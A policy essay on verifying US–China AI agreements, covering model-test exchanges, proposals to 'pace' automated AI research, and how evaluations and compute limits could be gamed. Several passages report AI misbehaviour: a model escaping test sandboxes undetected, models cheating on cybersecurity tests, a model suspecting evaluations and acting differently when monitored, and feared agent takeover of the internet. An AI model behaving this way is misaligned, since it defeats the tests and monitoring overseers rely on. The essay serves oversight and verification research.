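Even if both governments declared every chip, neither would know how dangerous the other's models are, or whether those models are being used to build their successors. Two ideas from 2026 depend on this information. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked Washington to prepare for "pacing", a slowdown of automated AI research.

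### What the proposals involve

A test exchange could be modest, with each side explaining how it checks whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Each side could also share the scores of particular models, which would reveal much more. Bessent spoke only of best practices, so his version would create few obligations that either side could break.

The July statement came from staff, including senior executives, at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other developers (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to work with other countries on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they were asking for a way to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

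Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer because models were helping to build the next generation, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, developers in democratic countries to coordinate their pace, and governments to seek an agreement with China. He described four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The third is a speed limit on self-improvement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed writing such a limit into American law.

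### Four claims that someone could check

Claims such as "our models are safe" and "we have slowed down" are too vague to verify. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, suggests that the parties agree on a few narrow claims and keep everything else secret, including the models, customers' data and the test questions. The two proposals can be broken into four such claims.

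| Claim | Possible check | What stays hidden | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one in use | Record a hash of the tested model, then replay some users' requests on a sealed copy | Stronger models that only the company's staff use | Test a cautious version, then give it new tools or instructions |
| The company ran the test as described | An outside evaluator repeats it, with some new questions | Earlier runs that the company threw away | Choose an easy test, or report only the best results |
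| Certain chips only serve a finished model | Network taps and reruns | What the model's answers are for | Have the finished model do AI research |
| Automated research uses no more than an agreed share of computing | Compare job records with project plans and staff interviews | The secrets of each project | Label research as product work |

The third claim offers limited reassurance because when an AI agent designs an experiment or writes training code, its chips are running a finished model, not training a new one. Monitors could correctly certify that a data centre did no training while thousands of agents there worked on the next model. The agents' experiments would usually need some training runs, which monitors might detect at another site, but those runs could be small.

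### Weaker tests and selective results

A government could make its models look less dangerous without falsifying scores, by limiting how many attempts a test allows. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a working cyberattack each time it attempts a task. A test that allows one attempt per task would give a score of about 10%. If the test allows ten independent attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the score rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both scores are accurate, but the first understates the risk because a real attacker can usually try more than once.

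The choice of what to count matters just as much. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of them. A government could truthfully report either the 45% or the 16%. The higher figure is more useful for judging what the model can do if someone gets past its refusals.

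A rival could catch both tricks if the two sides had agreed in advance on the number of attempts and the counting rule. Without such rules, a weak test looks like an ordinary difference in method. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept a separate one for its own use.

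Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models broke the rules in some cybersecurity tests, which can inflate their scores.

### When the model suspects a test

An honest company can run a good test and still get a misleading result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score is weak evidence of how it will behave with customers.

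Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves 0.5% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, it will misbehave in about 0.9% of them. In ordinary use it might suspect a test only 10% of the time, and so misbehave in about 9% of cases, about ten times the reported rate.

The 96% figure does not prove that such a gap exists, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. But AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. Repeating the test would not expose this problem, even if American and Chinese evaluators each ran it, agreed on 0.9% and exchanged the result in good faith.

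Records of real use are better evidence than test results because the model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. But they contain customers' private data, which companies won't readily show to a foreign government. Reading the model's written reasoning helps less than it used to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, while earlier models could do this only with six-minute problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

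### Measuring the speed of research

Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the American–Soviet talks that produced limits on long-range missiles in the 1970s. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement "from anywhere".

That is probably right for anyone outside a laboratory, but METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already made an estimate using inside access. It concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Its researchers had seen internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and had interviewed staff.

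But Anthropic removed much of the explanation before publication. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. This makes the trade-off between transparency and security unusually direct, because the same details are evidence that a company is speeding up. A Chinese reader of the published report has to take METR's word for the main finding. Anthropic also wanted the study, whereas a laboratory trying to hide its speed could keep its best model off the list.

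A limit on inputs, such as computing power, would be easier to state. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips promises to use no more than 10% of them for automated research, and reports using 8,000. Another 15,000 run agents that are improving a coding assistant, which the company sells and its own researchers use every day. If that work counts as research, the true share is 23%. The company can plausibly call it product development, and its job records will show the same label.

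An evaluator might catch the mislabeling by checking whether methods from the "product" project appear in the training code of the next model. That requires access to the code and enough time to read it. Even if the 10% figure were honest, it would not hold the pace of research steady, because more efficient methods get more research out of the same chips. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express.

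### Who gets inside the laboratory

Chinese officials have the broadest legal powers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators inspect a public service and make its provider explain where the training data came from and how the algorithms work. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists China with the EU and the United States as places where oversight bodies conduct safety audits, and warns that companies' self-reports can't replace outside checks. But the Chinese inspectors must keep commercial secrets, so Washington would learn what they found only if Beijing chose to share it. The rules also exempt work that serves no public users, which would include much automated AI research.

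A possible Chinese partner for exchanging test methods is the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network of institutes described in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Exchanging methods with it would not give access to any Chinese company's laboratory.

Amodei's plan would put evaluators inside each company permanently, with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work alongside bank staff. They would check the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei wrote that the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

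Anthropic has given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company computers, office space and roughly the access of its own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customers' data or the model's architecture, so they would miss some of the best evidence about real use and mislabelled research. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs approval to publish. Mowshowitz thinks companies have granted less access than they promised.

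Elsewhere in the United States, practice depends on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes it as legally unenforceable. The signatories agreed to work with an outside evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not specify a government auditor or a common way of testing. A company could satisfy it by hiring a lenient evaluator.

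None of these arrangements gives a foreign government first-hand evidence. Beijing would have to trust an American nonprofit that an American company had picked, and Washington would have to trust Chinese regulators. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers can download them and repeat Chinese safety tests without asking anyone. Chinese testers cannot do that with Claude or GPT-6, so if the two governments promised to exchange results, Beijing would have to take more on trust than Washington.

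### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises talks between Chinese and Western scientists, published Shih and colleagues' paper on verification. Its 12 authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong from China and Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh from the West. They discuss how to turn goals for governing AI into concrete claims, and three complementary ways to check those claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

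Embedded evaluators seem to belong under oversight, a hash of the tested model under proof, and network taps or sensors on chips under infrastructure. The four claims show why a verifier would want all three. If a company secretly replaces the model it tested, an evaluator may not notice, but the hash will no longer match. If the company labels research as product work, the hash will match and the chips will behave as declared, so probably only a person who asks what the project is for will find out. Oversight is also the easiest approach for a hostile government to obstruct, because it can choose whom the evaluators meet.

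Proof appeals to rivals because it requires little trust. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already show an outsider that something happened while keeping a model's weights and data secret. Dong also wants third parties to run safety tests that others can repeat. A proof can establish which model took a test, but not whether the test was hard enough.

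The joint authorship is a modest good sign because it shows that experts from both countries can agree on a vocabulary. The two governments have not agreed on what "major risk" or "serious incident" means. Joint authorship doesn't commit either government to anything, and the authors want more contact with officials and companies.

### Whether shared tests give away capabilities

A good test can also be a training tool. If a developer receives 1,000 hacking tasks with a program that scores the answers, it can train a model on them until the model hacks well. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons could reveal which steps experts consider hardest. American critics could reasonably object to giving such material to Beijing, and the Chinese army would presumably object to giving its own to Washington.

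Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that the danger of working together depends on what the two sides share. They think verification research and work on common protocols may be suitable for cooperation because these are less likely to advance dangerous capabilities or expose secrets. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly argues that shared technical metrics would hardly change the balance between the two countries.

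The reply works for counting rules and reporting formats, but not for complete sets of dangerous tasks. Governments could keep those secret, as Amodo suggests, but then neither could tell whether the other's test was easy. As a compromise, each side could write half the questions, and a secure facility could run them and release only the scores. The two countries could practise on an open-weight model first. If American and Chinese testers scored the same model at 20% and 60%, they would learn how much their methods differed before either had to disclose anything about a secret model.

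### Whether pacing rewards the cheat

The objection to pacing is simpler. A country that slows down will lose to one that only pretends to. Leavy (2026) makes the point in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among American companies, each of which would lose ground by slowing down alone.

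How much a country gains by cheating depends on how soon the other side finds out. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, and both countries agree to halve their speed. If China secretly continues at full speed, the American lead shrinks by half a month every month. The United States would still be five months ahead if it discovered the cheating after six months, and would lose its lead after 16. If the United States cheated instead, China would fall from eight months behind to 11 in the first six months. The leader can therefore tolerate slower detection, and China has more reason to insist on good verification. The American lead would offer less protection if automated research speeds itself up, because a few months of cheating could then gain China much more.

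Amodei would protect the American lead with tighter controls on chips and model copying. That may reassure Washington, but it makes the offer look worse in Beijing. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The New Indian Express cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, but not if its chip supply is cut. If that is right, showing Beijing the evidence from incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion might do more to pace AI development than another export rule.

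Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, prefers "AI safety in parallel", the approach MacCarthy and Schonander borrowed for their narrow talks. Better testing suits this approach because a country benefits from knowing its own models' faults whatever its rival does. A slowdown that requires sacrifice suits it only if a government would want one even if its rival kept going.

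The July statement is easier to defend than a slowdown, because Washington could develop the tools without slowing down. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that countries could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, though some would need major investment in equipment. That equipment may not be ready in time. In September, Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be able to take over the entire internet.
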